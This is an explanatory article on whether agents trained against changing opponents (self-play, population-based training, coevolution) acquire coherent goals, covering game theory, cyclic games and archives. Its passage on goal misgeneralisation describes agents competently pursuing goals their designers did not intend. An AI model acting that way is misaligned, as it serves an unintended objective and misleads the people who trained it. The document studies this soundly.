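# Do Agents Trained Against Shifting Opponents Acquire Coherent Goals?

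## What does training against shifting opponents involve, and what might the agent be pursuing?

Self-play and population-based training teach a computer program to play a competitive game by having it play other learning programs, often copies of itself, instead of a fixed set of opponents. The approach became famous in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) lists self-play among the four main techniques behind programs that play chess and Go better than any human.

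Because the opponents change during training, what the agent must do to succeed changes too. This makes it unclear what the trained agent is pursuing. It might aim to win, or to beat the particular opponents it met in training, or it might have no single aim.

### Learning from reward

An agent, in this field, is a program that observes a situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Usually the policy is a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the target as the expected sum of rewards:

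$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken at that step, $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. For a robot in a maze with fixed walls, this target is steady because a route that is shorter today will still be shorter tomorrow.

An opponent unsettles it, because what follows a move now depends on the reply. From one player's side, the chance that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ is

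$$\sum_b T(s' \mid s, a, b)\,\pi_{\text{opp}}(b \mid s)$$

where $b$ runs over the opponent's possible actions, $T$ stands for the rules of the game and $\pi_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's policy. The rules stay put, but if the opponent is learning, $\pi_{\text{opp}}$ does not. A chess trap that wins a game against a beginner in the first week of training may lose a piece in the second.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this more abstractly. Let $\phi(v, w)$ measure how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, with positive numbers for wins. When $w$ is fixed, $\phi(v, w)$ is a score for $v$ alone, which training can try to raise. Each opponent defines a different score, so an agent whose opponents keep changing is trained to raise one score for a while and then another, and raising the new score may lower the previous one.

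### Self-play: chess

Self-play is training in which an agent's opponent is its current self or an earlier copy. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used it to build AlphaZero, which started with nothing but the rules of the game. Training runs in a loop:

1. The network starts with random settings. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
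2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead through simulated games, in which the same network guides the choices of both sides, and it favours the moves that the search visited most.
3. At the end the rules give a score: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the preferences of the search.
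5. The adjusted network plays both sides of the next games.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the reigning champion among chess programs. In a hundred games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 and drew the other 72.

AlphaZero always played against its latest version, so whenever the agent improved, its opponent did too. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far generated the training games until a newer one beat it by a set margin. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes further variants that draw the opponent at random from all earlier copies, or from the more recent ones. These make the agent more robust, since an agent that faces only its newest copy can end up cycling through the same strategies.

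Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, so "winning in general" here means winning at one particular game against any opponent, not being good at games overall.

### Population-based training: Capture the Flag

Population-based training means training many agents at once, copying and varying the better ones and dropping the worse. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), each member of the population trains by itself for a while. It may then copy a better performer's network and settings (such as the step size for each adjustment), change those settings at random, and go back to training.

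Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, applied the cycle to the video game Quake III Arena. In its Capture the Flag mode, two teams try to carry off each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The researchers trained 30 agents together. They drew teammates and opponents for each match from this population, favoring players of similar skill because agents learn little from a match whose result is predictable. Mutated copies of better agents replaced the weak ones.

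A single win or loss after thousands of actions gives the training algorithm very little information to learn from, so Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent an internal reward that assigned values to game events such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to increase this internal reward, while the population-level process changed the values and kept the ones whose agents won matches. Training therefore rewarded flag events from moment to moment and victories over the longer run. As long as the two occur together, an observer cannot tell from the agent's play which of them it is pursuing, if it is pursuing either.

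Designers sometimes give an agent a narrower objective on purpose. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a report on a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, describes a training league in which one agent's objective might be to beat one specific competitor. Another agent might have to beat a whole range of competitors while building more of a particular unit.

### What good play means in rock-paper-scissors

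A few terms from game theory help here, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain them. It is a zero-sum game: whatever one player gains the other loses, so the two payoffs always add up to zero. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. A mixed strategy picks actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Nash (1951) proved in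 *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is for both players to mix equally. Suppose one player does so and the other plays rock. A third of the time the mixer also plays rock and ties, a third of the time paper wins, and a third of the time scissors loses:

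$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = 0$$

The sum is also zero against paper and against scissors. Any other opponent plays some mix of the three moves, so the average result is still zero. Equal mixing therefore ties on average with every opponent, including one who knows the strategy. Its exploitability, meaning how much it loses to an opponent built to beat it, is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability averages zero against any opponent. Against one who plays rock 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, always playing paper does better, earning 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game. But always playing paper loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. The strategy that earns the most against one opponent is therefore not necessarily safe against others, and it can lose badly when the opponent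 changes.

No policy in this game beats every opponent, so "winning in general" could only describe what an agent aims for, not the results it gets.

### Three readings of the trained agent

A coherent goal here means a single ranking of outcomes that predicts the agent's behaviour across opponents, including unfamiliar ones. For a board game, the obvious candidate ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The agent's moves can vary with the opponent while the ranking stays the same. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who wants to win plays paper against someone who favours rock and scissors against someone who favours paper.

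The prediction has to allow for limited skill, because a novice who blunders away a queen still wants to win. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly distinguishes between a trained policy that acts incompetently in new conditions and one that competently advances a goal its designers did not intend. A lost game alone does not show which of these happened, but the way the agent lost might.

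Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, but a hypothetical case is enough to distinguish the goals the agent might be pursuing. Suppose an agent plays Capture the Flag, and every opponent in its training population rushes for the flag at the start. The agent learns to win by guarding its base and then counterattacking. Suppose it then meets a team that never leaves its own base.

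If the agent is pursuing *winning in general*, it gives up guarding and goes after the other flag once guarding no longer helps it win. Under this reading alone, the agent drops a habit that always worked in training as soon as the habit stops helping it win against a new opponent, provided it has the skill to do something else.

The agent may be trying to beat the particular opponents it met in training. If so, when it faces new opponents who never rush, it will still defend skilfully against a rush on every map, because its play is a best response to the old ones. An observer could predict its mistakes by working out what would have been right against the training opponents. Under the other two readings, its mistakes would be less systematic.

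The agent may be following a mix of heuristics with no single aim. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ties a cue to an action, such as "stay put when no teammate is near". The agent might guard in one corridor and attack in another because the corridors resemble different scenes from training. Its choices would then change with details that matter neither to the opponent nor to the score, which we could not predict from any ranking of outcomes.

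There is no sharp line between these descriptions. An agent with enough well-fitted heuristics would behave very much like one that wants to win, and so would an agent with a policy for beating past opponents, if those opponents had been varied enough. The same agent might also fit one description early in a game and another near the end.

### Why the reward does not settle it

The tempting answer is that the agent got +1 for winning and so it wants to win. The trouble is where the reward was paid. Call the set of opponents that an agent meets in training, with their frequencies, its opponent pool, and let $q(w)$ be the share of games against opponent $w$. At any given moment, training pushes up the average

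$$J(\pi) = \sum_w q(w)\,\phi(\pi, w)$$

An opponent outside the pool has $q(w) = 0$ and drops out of the sum, so two policies that play identically against everyone in the pool get identical scores, however differently they would play against anyone else. If the pool holds only rock-players and paper-players, the policy "always paper" never loses. It earns the same reward as a policy that would also switch to rock on meeting scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues use the same example to warn against drawing strong conclusions from a finite population, because an agent that looks plainly inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet.

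Research on single agents calls this gap goal misgeneralisation. In *CoinRun* (2023), it occurs when an agent's behaviour maximises both the intended reward and some other reward in training, but only the other reward in new environments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the problem to features of the environment that correlate with reward during training but not later. In one example, an agent that had used keys to open boxes kept competently collecting keys at test time, after most of them had stopped being useful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended behaviour in the new setting. Without this condition, a failure caused by lack of skill might be mistaken for the pursuit of a different goal.

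In these cases the environment changes. An opponent is part of a player's environment, so the argument also applies when the opponent changes.

Training against a varied pool of opponents removes many narrow policies that would survive training against a fixed opponent, because a habit that beats only one kind of player stops working once the pool contains players who can exploit it. But the members of the pool usually share a training method and often a common ancestor, so a weakness common to all of them may go unexploited throughout training.

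In an early test against outsiders, Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional games testers, who could talk to each other freely, play continuously against a fixed pair of trained agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, so the agents won more than two thirds. No human had taken part in the training, so a policy that worked only against the quirks of its 30 fellow agents would probably have done much worse. But either a broad stock of sound heuristics or an aim to win could have produced that score. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how the agents changed their play when the testers changed theirs, which the win rate does not show.

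## Does self-play improve any single quantity?

If each new version of an agent in self-play beats the one before it, the agent may be getting steadily better at the game. Or it may be cycling through strategies, like someone who switches from rock to paper to scissors and always beats their own previous choice. Which it does depends largely on the game.

### Each opponent sets its own objective

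Balduzzi and colleagues describe games at the level of whole agents instead of single moves, using the score $\phi(v, w)$ of agent $v$ against agent $w$. If every game ends in a win or a loss, $\phi$ can be the probability that $v$ wins minus one half, so an agent that wins 70% of its games against $w$ scores 0.2. The one requirement is that whatever $v$ gains, $w$ loses:

$$\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$$

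In a functional-form game, the type of network is part of the game, so chess between small networks and chess between large ones are different games, even though the rules are the same.

An agent $v$ has score $\phi_w(v)$ against a fixed opponent $w$. In self-play, the training algorithm looks for a new agent $v_{t+1}$ that beats a frozen copy of the current agent $v_t$, and the objective then changes from $\phi_{v_t}$ to $\phi_{v_{t+1}}$. This basic version tests the new agent only against $v_t$, not against $v_1$ or any other opponent.

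### Transitive games

In a transitive game, one rating per agent settles who beats whom. If $f$ is the rating, then

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a game where each agent is a number and the higher number wins by the difference, the opponent only subtracts a constant from the agent's score. An agent that does as well as possible against one opponent therefore does as well as possible against every other, so all the objectives $\phi_w$ have the same peak.

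Self-play works well here. If $v_{t+1}$ beats $v_t$, then its rating must be higher. The margins also add up:

$$\phi(v_3, v_1) = \phi(v_3, v_2) + \phi(v_2, v_1)$$

If both terms on the right are positive, so is the one on the left. So if each agent beats its parent, it beats its grandparent by a larger margin, and so on back to the first agent. Self-play in such a game therefore improves a single quantity, $f$.

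Training against a fixed opponent would also raise $f$, but the results level off. A strong player beats a beginner about 100% of the time, and becoming stronger hardly changes that. Suppose the probability of winning follows the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in ratings. The slope of the curve is 0.25 at $d = 0$ and about 0.007 at $d = 5$, so the same small gain in rating changes the probability of winning nearly forty times less at $d = 5$. The training algorithm then has little signal to learn from. Self-play keeps $d$ at 0, where the curve is steepest, because the opponent is a copy of the agent.

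### The disc game

For the opposite case, Balduzzi and colleagues use what they call the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, and the result is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the coordinates of $v$. Geometrically, an agent beats every opponent that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle play rock-paper-scissors with one another.

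Let the disc have radius 1, start self-play at the point (1, 0), and replace the agent each time by the best response to it:

| Agent | Position | Result against the previous agent | Result against agent 1 | Average result over the whole disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 0 |

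After four wins by the largest possible margin, the agent is back where it started. Agent 4 is the product of three generations of improvement, yet it loses to agent 1 by the largest possible margin. Every entry in the last column is zero because each opponent $w$ has a counterpart on the opposite side of the disc, at $-w$, against which the result is exactly reversed. The game is cyclic because every agent's wins against some agents are balanced by its losses to others.

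An engineer watching this run might not notice the problem, especially if training moves in small steps. Compare two agents that are both close to (1, 0), say $v = (1 + a, b)$ and $w = (1 + c, d)$, where the offsets are small. Then

$$\phi(v, w) = d - b + (ad - bc)$$

If the offsets are around 0.1, the first part is around 0.1 and the bracket is around 0.01. Without the bracket, the result is a difference of two ratings, where $-b$ is the rating of $v$. A tournament among recent copies would therefore appear to show steady progress up a ranking, even though the game as a whole has no such ranking.

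This holds beyond the disc. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, proved that when results change smoothly with an agent's traits, the cyclic part of those results shrinks faster than the transitive part as the agents become more alike. The exception is a group gathered around a point where self-play has no direction of improvement, such as the centre of the disc. Cycles persist in such a group however similar the agents are. So a clean ranking of an agent's successive copies is weak evidence that it has improved against anyone else.

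### Most games are a mixture

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every functional-form game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one:

$$\phi(v, w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + \psi(v, w)$$

Let $f(v)$, the rating of agent $v$, be its average result against all agents. Subtracting the rating difference $f(v) - f(w)$ from the result $\phi(v, w)$ leaves $\psi(v, w)$. For every agent $v$, $\psi(v, w)$ averages to zero over all opponents $w$, so $\psi$ is by definition a cyclic game.

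In one mixed game, each agent has a skill level as well as a position on the disc, and the result is the difference in skill plus the result of the disc game. Self-play raises an agent's skill while moving it around the disc. A new agent may lose to an old copy with a favorable position. But the disc game contributes at most 1 to the result, so once the new agent leads by more than 1 in skill, it beats the old copy whatever their positions. Cycles in a game therefore need not prevent lasting progress, provided that skill can keep rising.

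There is a catch in the word "average", because an average over opponents needs weights. In rock-paper-scissors with equal weights, all three moves get a rating of zero. Suppose instead that half the opponents play rock, a quarter play paper and a quarter play scissors. Then

$$f(\text{rock}) = 0, \qquad f(\text{paper}) = +0.25, \qquad f(\text{scissors}) = -0.25$$

Paper is now the "best" move and scissors the "worst", though the rules haven't changed. In a purely transitive game, changing the weights shifts every rating by the same amount, so the order stays the same. In any other game, the ratings depend on the opponent pool. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that the Elo ratings used in chess have the same weakness.

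So even the part of a game that looks like general ability may be ability against a particular pool of opponents. This bears on the interpretation that an agent pursues winning in general, because an agent could have a high average against its own pool and a low one against another without changing how it plays.

### Why gradient learning goes round in circles

Neural networks are trained in small steps rather than jumping straight to a best response. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction of change to the network's settings that would raise the score fastest, and moves the settings slightly in that direction. Like large jumps, these small steps can fail to settle down, even in a game with only two numbers.

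One player chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$. The payoff to the second player is $xy$, and the first player loses that amount. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. The first player wants $xy$ to be small, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $y$, so it moves $x$ against $y$. The second player wants $xy$ to be large and moves $y$ along with $x$. If both move at the same time with step size $h$, the new values are

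$$x' = x - hy, \qquad y' = y + hx$$

Now compute the squared distance from the equilibrium:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = x^2 - 2hxy + h^2y^2 + y^2 + 2hxy + h^2x^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

The two middle terms cancel, so each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + h^2$, which is 1.01 when $h = 0.1$. After 100 steps, the players have gone round the equilibrium roughly one and a half times, and the squared distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$. The distance itself has grown by the square root of that factor, about 1.64.

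The players moved at the same time, but each player's move would have had its intended effect if the other had stayed put. The change in $x$ alone would have lowered the payoff by $hy^2$, as the first player wanted, and the change in $y$ alone would have raised it by $hx^2$, as the second player wanted.

Smaller steps slow the players' outward drift, but no step size brings them in. Taking 1,000 steps of 0.01 covers about the same number of turns and leaves them 5% further out instead of 64%. Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, derived the same growth factor for part of a very simple generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. They compare the players to someone on a merry-go-round who wants to reach the middle and should walk at right angles to the direction of travel. Training methods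 that damp the cycle do something similar.

The calculation carries over to an agent playing itself in the disc game. Its gradient against its own frozen copy is $(v_2, -v_1)$, which is at right angles to its position, so each step again multiplies its squared distance from the centre by $1 + h^2$ until it reaches the rim. The agent at the centre ties with everyone. An agent at distance $r$ can lose by as much as $r$, so each new agent is easier to exploit than the one before it, even though it beats that agent.

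### A direction of travel with no summit

In the $xy$ game, training does not steadily raise any other quantity, at least in the limit of very small steps. In that limit, the players move in a circle around the equilibrium. If their direction of travel were the gradient of some function $L$, then $L$ would rise all the way around the circle and be higher after one full turn than at the start. That is impossible, because the players are back where they started and $L$ has only one value at each point.

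The same thing follows from calculus. If the update directions $(-y, x)$ were the gradient of $L$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = -y \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = x$$

Differentiating the left equation by $y$ gives −1, and differentiating the right one by $x$ gives +1. If the two equations were the partial derivatives of a single smooth function, these numbers would be equal, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Gemp and Mahadevan use this test to distinguish an ordinary optimisation problem, where the matrix of such derivatives is symmetric, from a game with rotation.

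With steps of ordinary size, the distance from the equilibrium reliably increases, which is not an improvement in the usual sense.

In a purely cyclic game, training maximises no single quantity over the whole run, only a different score at each moment, so the common argument that an agent must want whatever its training maximised does not apply. The finished agent could still have a goal. In principle, a network could learn a policy that works out what beats its current opponent and then plays it, but the evidence for that would have to come from the agent's behaviour rather than the training objective.

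Evolutionary biologists' standard model of this situation is the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads when it does better than average against the current population. Its success can therefore change what selection favours next.

### How cyclic are real games?

Rock-paper-scissors and the disc game are toy examples. If chess and Go are nearly transitive, people who train agents to play them need not worry about the problems these examples illustrate.

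Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of that skill. The top narrows to a point at both ends because there are few ways to play superbly and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in between, where many styles of play beat one another in circles.

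They proved that the wide part can be enormous. In Go there is a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first. The proof is a trick, though a neat one:

1. Give every strategy an identity number.
2. Each player spends its opening moves placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes its number. There are 180 points to fill, which allows about 1,000 bits.
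3. Each player decodes the other's number and looks up, in a table fixed beforehand, which of them is supposed to win.
4. The designated loser resigns.

Since the table can be anything, it can contain a cycle through all $2^{1000}$ strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible player would play like this, and that the theorem does not establish the spinning-top shape. The theorem shows that vast cycles are possible in Go, but not whether an agent would encounter any during training.

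The researchers ran experiments on real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 agents using standard search programs that looked ahead by different amounts. They varied the random seeds so that programs with the same search depth would play differently. Some agents were designed to lose, so that the sample would cover the bottom of the spinning top, which represents the weakest play. For StarCraft II, the researchers used agents from AlphaStar's training.

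They then played the agents against one another and sorted them with a method they call Nash clustering. The method finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole table of results, and the agents used in that equilibrium form the first cluster. It then removes those agents and repeats the process with the rest to form the second cluster, and so on. In a transitive game, each cluster contains only the best remaining agent, while in rock-paper-scissors all three moves fall into one cluster. The size of a cluster therefore indicates how much cycling there is at that level.

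In all the real games, the clusters were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends. The disc game did not have this shape, and neither did Blotto, a game from economics in which two players divide a budget among several battlefields. In Blotto the clusters keep growing towards the top, because better play means randomising among more options.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning on these tables of results. They started with a few of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the current group on average, choosing the weakest when several qualified. Small groups got stuck in cycles in every real game, but a large enough group reached the best agent in almost all of these games. No group size was enough in the disc game. In a purely transitive game, a group of one, which is plain self-play, was sufficient. Always choosing the weakest qualifying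 agent makes this a harsh test, and an actual training algorithm might skip some of the cycles.

The main doubt about the experiment is that its sample may not be representative. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, and a thousand search programs are a tiny and rather uniform selection from them. An unusual strategy that beats the strongest agents would not appear in the table unless someone had thought to include it. Cebra and Strang point out that Go was thought to be highly transitive until researchers found programs that defeat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs.

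### Evidence from human games

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human chess. They collected over one billion game records from the online servers Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 games per month from Lichess. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and calculated each band's average score against every other band, counting both colours. They then applied Nash clustering to this table and counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles passing through each band. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined. Most players' ratings also fall in this range, and the researchers suggest that players get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many different styles.

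The agreement with the spinning top is striking, but weaknesses in the method could account for some of it. Where two bands had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the score predicted by the Elo formula, which is transitive by construction. These gaps are most likely at the extremes of the scale, where there are few players, so the predicted scores could cause some of the narrowing there. The count of cycles also treats any average score above zero as a win, however small, and neighbouring bands are so evenly matched that chance could decide which one counts as the winner.

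Treating a rating band as a single strategy can also hide cycles within the band. Suppose that among players rated 1500, attackers beat defenders, defenders beat gamblers, and gamblers beat attackers. Their results are averaged together, so the cycle does not appear in the table. The chess study may therefore overstate cycling between ratings while leaving out the cycles between styles that the hypothesis is about.

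Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, repeated the analysis for xiangqi (Chinese chess) with just over 10,000 human games and again found the most cycling at middling ratings. They used the same bands and filled gaps the same way, but presumably had more gaps to fill because they had so much less data.

Li and colleagues' other result bears more directly on self-play. They trained a xiangqi program in the style of AlphaZero and saved copies along the way. Three of these copies formed a cycle: A beat B 62% of the time, B beat C 54% of the time, and C beat A 63% of the time. Each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, chance alone moves such a percentage by about five points either way, so 54% is hardly distinguishable from an even match. If the true figure were 49%, the three copies would have an ordinary ranking, with C first and B last. The result is suggestive, and a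 few thousand more games would settle whether the cycle is real.

### Where "getting better" has a meaning

The evidence suggests that in games like chess, the difference between weak and strong play is much larger than differences of style. A program that has gone from beginner to master has become better at chess, since it will beat nearly any beginner, whichever opponents it trained against. But among agents of similar, middling strength, which one is better often depends on the opponents. Self-play that starts at this level could go around in cycles for some time. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that built-in search, or initial training on human games, helps by starting an agent at a higher level, where there are fewer cycles.

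Along the transitive part of a game, learning to beat the opponents in the training pool also makes an agent better against opponents outside it. A high win rate against weaker, unfamiliar opponents is therefore weak evidence that an agent pursues winning in general, because an agent that had only learned to beat its training partners would also do well against them. A better test would use an opponent that is about as strong as the training partners but plays in a style none of them used, so that the replies that worked in training no longer work.

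## What counts as a solution when the opponents are evolving too?

Researchers who evolve computer programs faced changing opponents long before AlphaZero. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores candidates with a fixed formula, copies the best ones with small random changes (mutations) and discards the worst. A coevolutionary algorithm instead scores each candidate by its results against rivals or tests that are also evolving. According to *Coevolutionary Principles*, a survey by Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, the method is for problems where nobody knows a function that would evaluate a candidate directly. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, Edwin de Jong, who co-wrote the survey, describes self-play as a special case of coevolution.

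In a well-known early success, Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. He evolved the test lists alongside them and rewarded the lists that the networks failed to sort. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge recount in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest* (2022) that this improved the results significantly. Cartlidge notes in *Rules of Engagement* (2004) that the resulting network was one comparison longer than the best one known.

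Everyone agrees that a correct sorting network sorts every list. But games rarely have a player who beats every opponent, so "best" can mean several things.

### Five meanings of "best"

Sevan Ficici argued in a 2004 doctoral thesis that the designer of a coevolutionary algorithm must first choose a solution concept, a rule that determines which candidates or mixtures of candidates count as solutions. If the designer doesn't choose one, the way the algorithm scores and selects candidates acts as the solution concept, and it may not be the one the designer would have chosen.

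Suppose there are three candidates and three tests, where each test is an opponent and each entry is the candidate's win rate against it:

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The strictest solution concept requires a candidate to do best on every test at once. No candidate meets it, because A does best on the first two tests and C does best on the third.

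A is the solution under *highest average score*. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2007) calls this concept maximum expected utility, because it maximises the expected result against a randomly drawn opponent.

Under *best worst case*, the solution is B, which never drops below 0.5.

The *Nash equilibrium* also allows mixtures of candidates. Here the opponent chooses the test and wants the candidate to lose. If a player uses A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, the win rates on the three tests are

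$$0.2 + 0.7p, \qquad 0.3 + 0.6p, \qquad 1 - 0.9p$$

The first rises with $p$ and the third falls. At $p = 0.5$, both equal 0.55 and the second equals 0.6, so mixing A and C equally guarantees 0.55. No mixture guarantees more, because an opponent who uses test 1 with probability 9/16 and test 3 with probability 7/16 holds A and C to 0.55 and B to 0.5.

The *Pareto set* contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. All three candidates are in the set, including B, even though the equal mixture of A and C beats B on every test.

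In this example, test 2 ranks the candidates in the same order as test 1, so removing it changes neither the Pareto set nor the equilibrium. Removing it does change the highest average, which becomes C's 0.6, against 0.5 for the other two. An average counts similar opponents separately, so it favors candidates that do well against the most common kind.

De Jong and Pollack proved that for any given set of candidates, a limited set of tests can replace all possible tests without changing which candidates dominate which. In a small version of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches, the 144 strategies reduce to six distinct ones for the first player and nine for the second. This is encouraging for anyone choosing training opponents, but a new candidate may have a weakness that the old tests do not reveal.

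These concepts describe the target of a search, not any agent's goals, but they show that "winning in general" is less definite than it sounds. A player who only wants to win would use A against a random test, C against test 3, and the equal mixture against an opponent free to choose the test. A player who could recognise the test early enough to switch between A and C would score 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and would be the solution under all five concepts.

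### How the search goes wrong

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved neural networks to control small wheeled robots. The predators had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast. Each population had 100 members, and the researchers scored each robot against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. Both sides went round in a cycle:

1. Predators chase the prey, which works against prey that sit still near a wall.
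2. The prey start moving fast and outrun the chasers.
3. Predators stay roughly where they are and strike when fast prey come close.
4. The prey go back to sitting still, out of reach of predators that wait, so chasing pays off again.

In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and came back at generations 58 and 98. The first absence lasted about 22 generations, so the strategy had dropped out of the ten-generation pool well before it returned.

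Language models trained against each other may also cycle. *PopuLoRA* (2026) describes training in which some models set reasoning problems and others solve them, and the lead alternates between the two groups throughout. This alternation does not show whether the models are cycling, because it would also occur if both groups were steadily improving.

Disengagement is a different failure, in which one side wins so consistently that selection stops. If every candidate loses every game, they all have the same score, and which ones reproduce is a matter of luck. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrated this with a simple game. Each individual is a string of 100 binary digits, and the string with more ones wins. Selection depends only on who won, not on how many ones a string has. The researchers biased mutation towards 75 ones in one population, the favoured one, and towards 25 in the other.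 Both populations climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. By then, every member of the favoured population was beating every opponent it met. With selection gone, the favoured population drifted to about 75 ones and the other fell back to about 25. The favoured population kept winning every game, but its strings were well short of the nearly 100 ones that both populations reached when mutation had no bias.

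One remedy is to stop rewarding the stronger side for winning everything. If $x$ is the share of games that an individual wins, its reward becomes

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}$$

where $v$ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. At $v = 0.5$, this equals $4x - 4x^2$, which is 1 for an individual that wins half its games and 0 for one that wins them all. Agents trained this way come out of a competition in which selection did not favour winning as often as possible. An observer who knew only that they had competed would guess wrongly about what they had been selected for.

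Forgetting is the loss of an ability that earlier agents had. It can happen when the opponents that required the ability leave the pool, or because mutation damages good strategies faster than selection copies them. Benford and Lehre (2025) studied the second cause in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*. In a strict equilibrium, a player who changes strategy alone does worse. Suppose mutation leaves a pair of strategies intact 80% of the time. Then, roughly, selection must pick the equilibrium pair at more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its current share of the population, or the pair will dwindle. If selection exceeds this threshold by a fixed margin, the population very probably keeps the equilibrium for a time that grows exponentially with the population's size. The result does not cover rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium is not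 strict because every move does equally well against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often.

### What an archive can guarantee

The usual defence against cycling and forgetting is an archive, a store of old individuals that stay available as opponents after they have left the population. Four designs are common:

| Archive | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Hall of fame | The best individual of every generation |
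| Pareto archive | Individuals that no other dominates, and the tests that tell them apart |
| Nash memory | A mixture that no strategy found so far beats |
| MaxSolve | A limited number of candidates with the highest scores, and the tests they solve |

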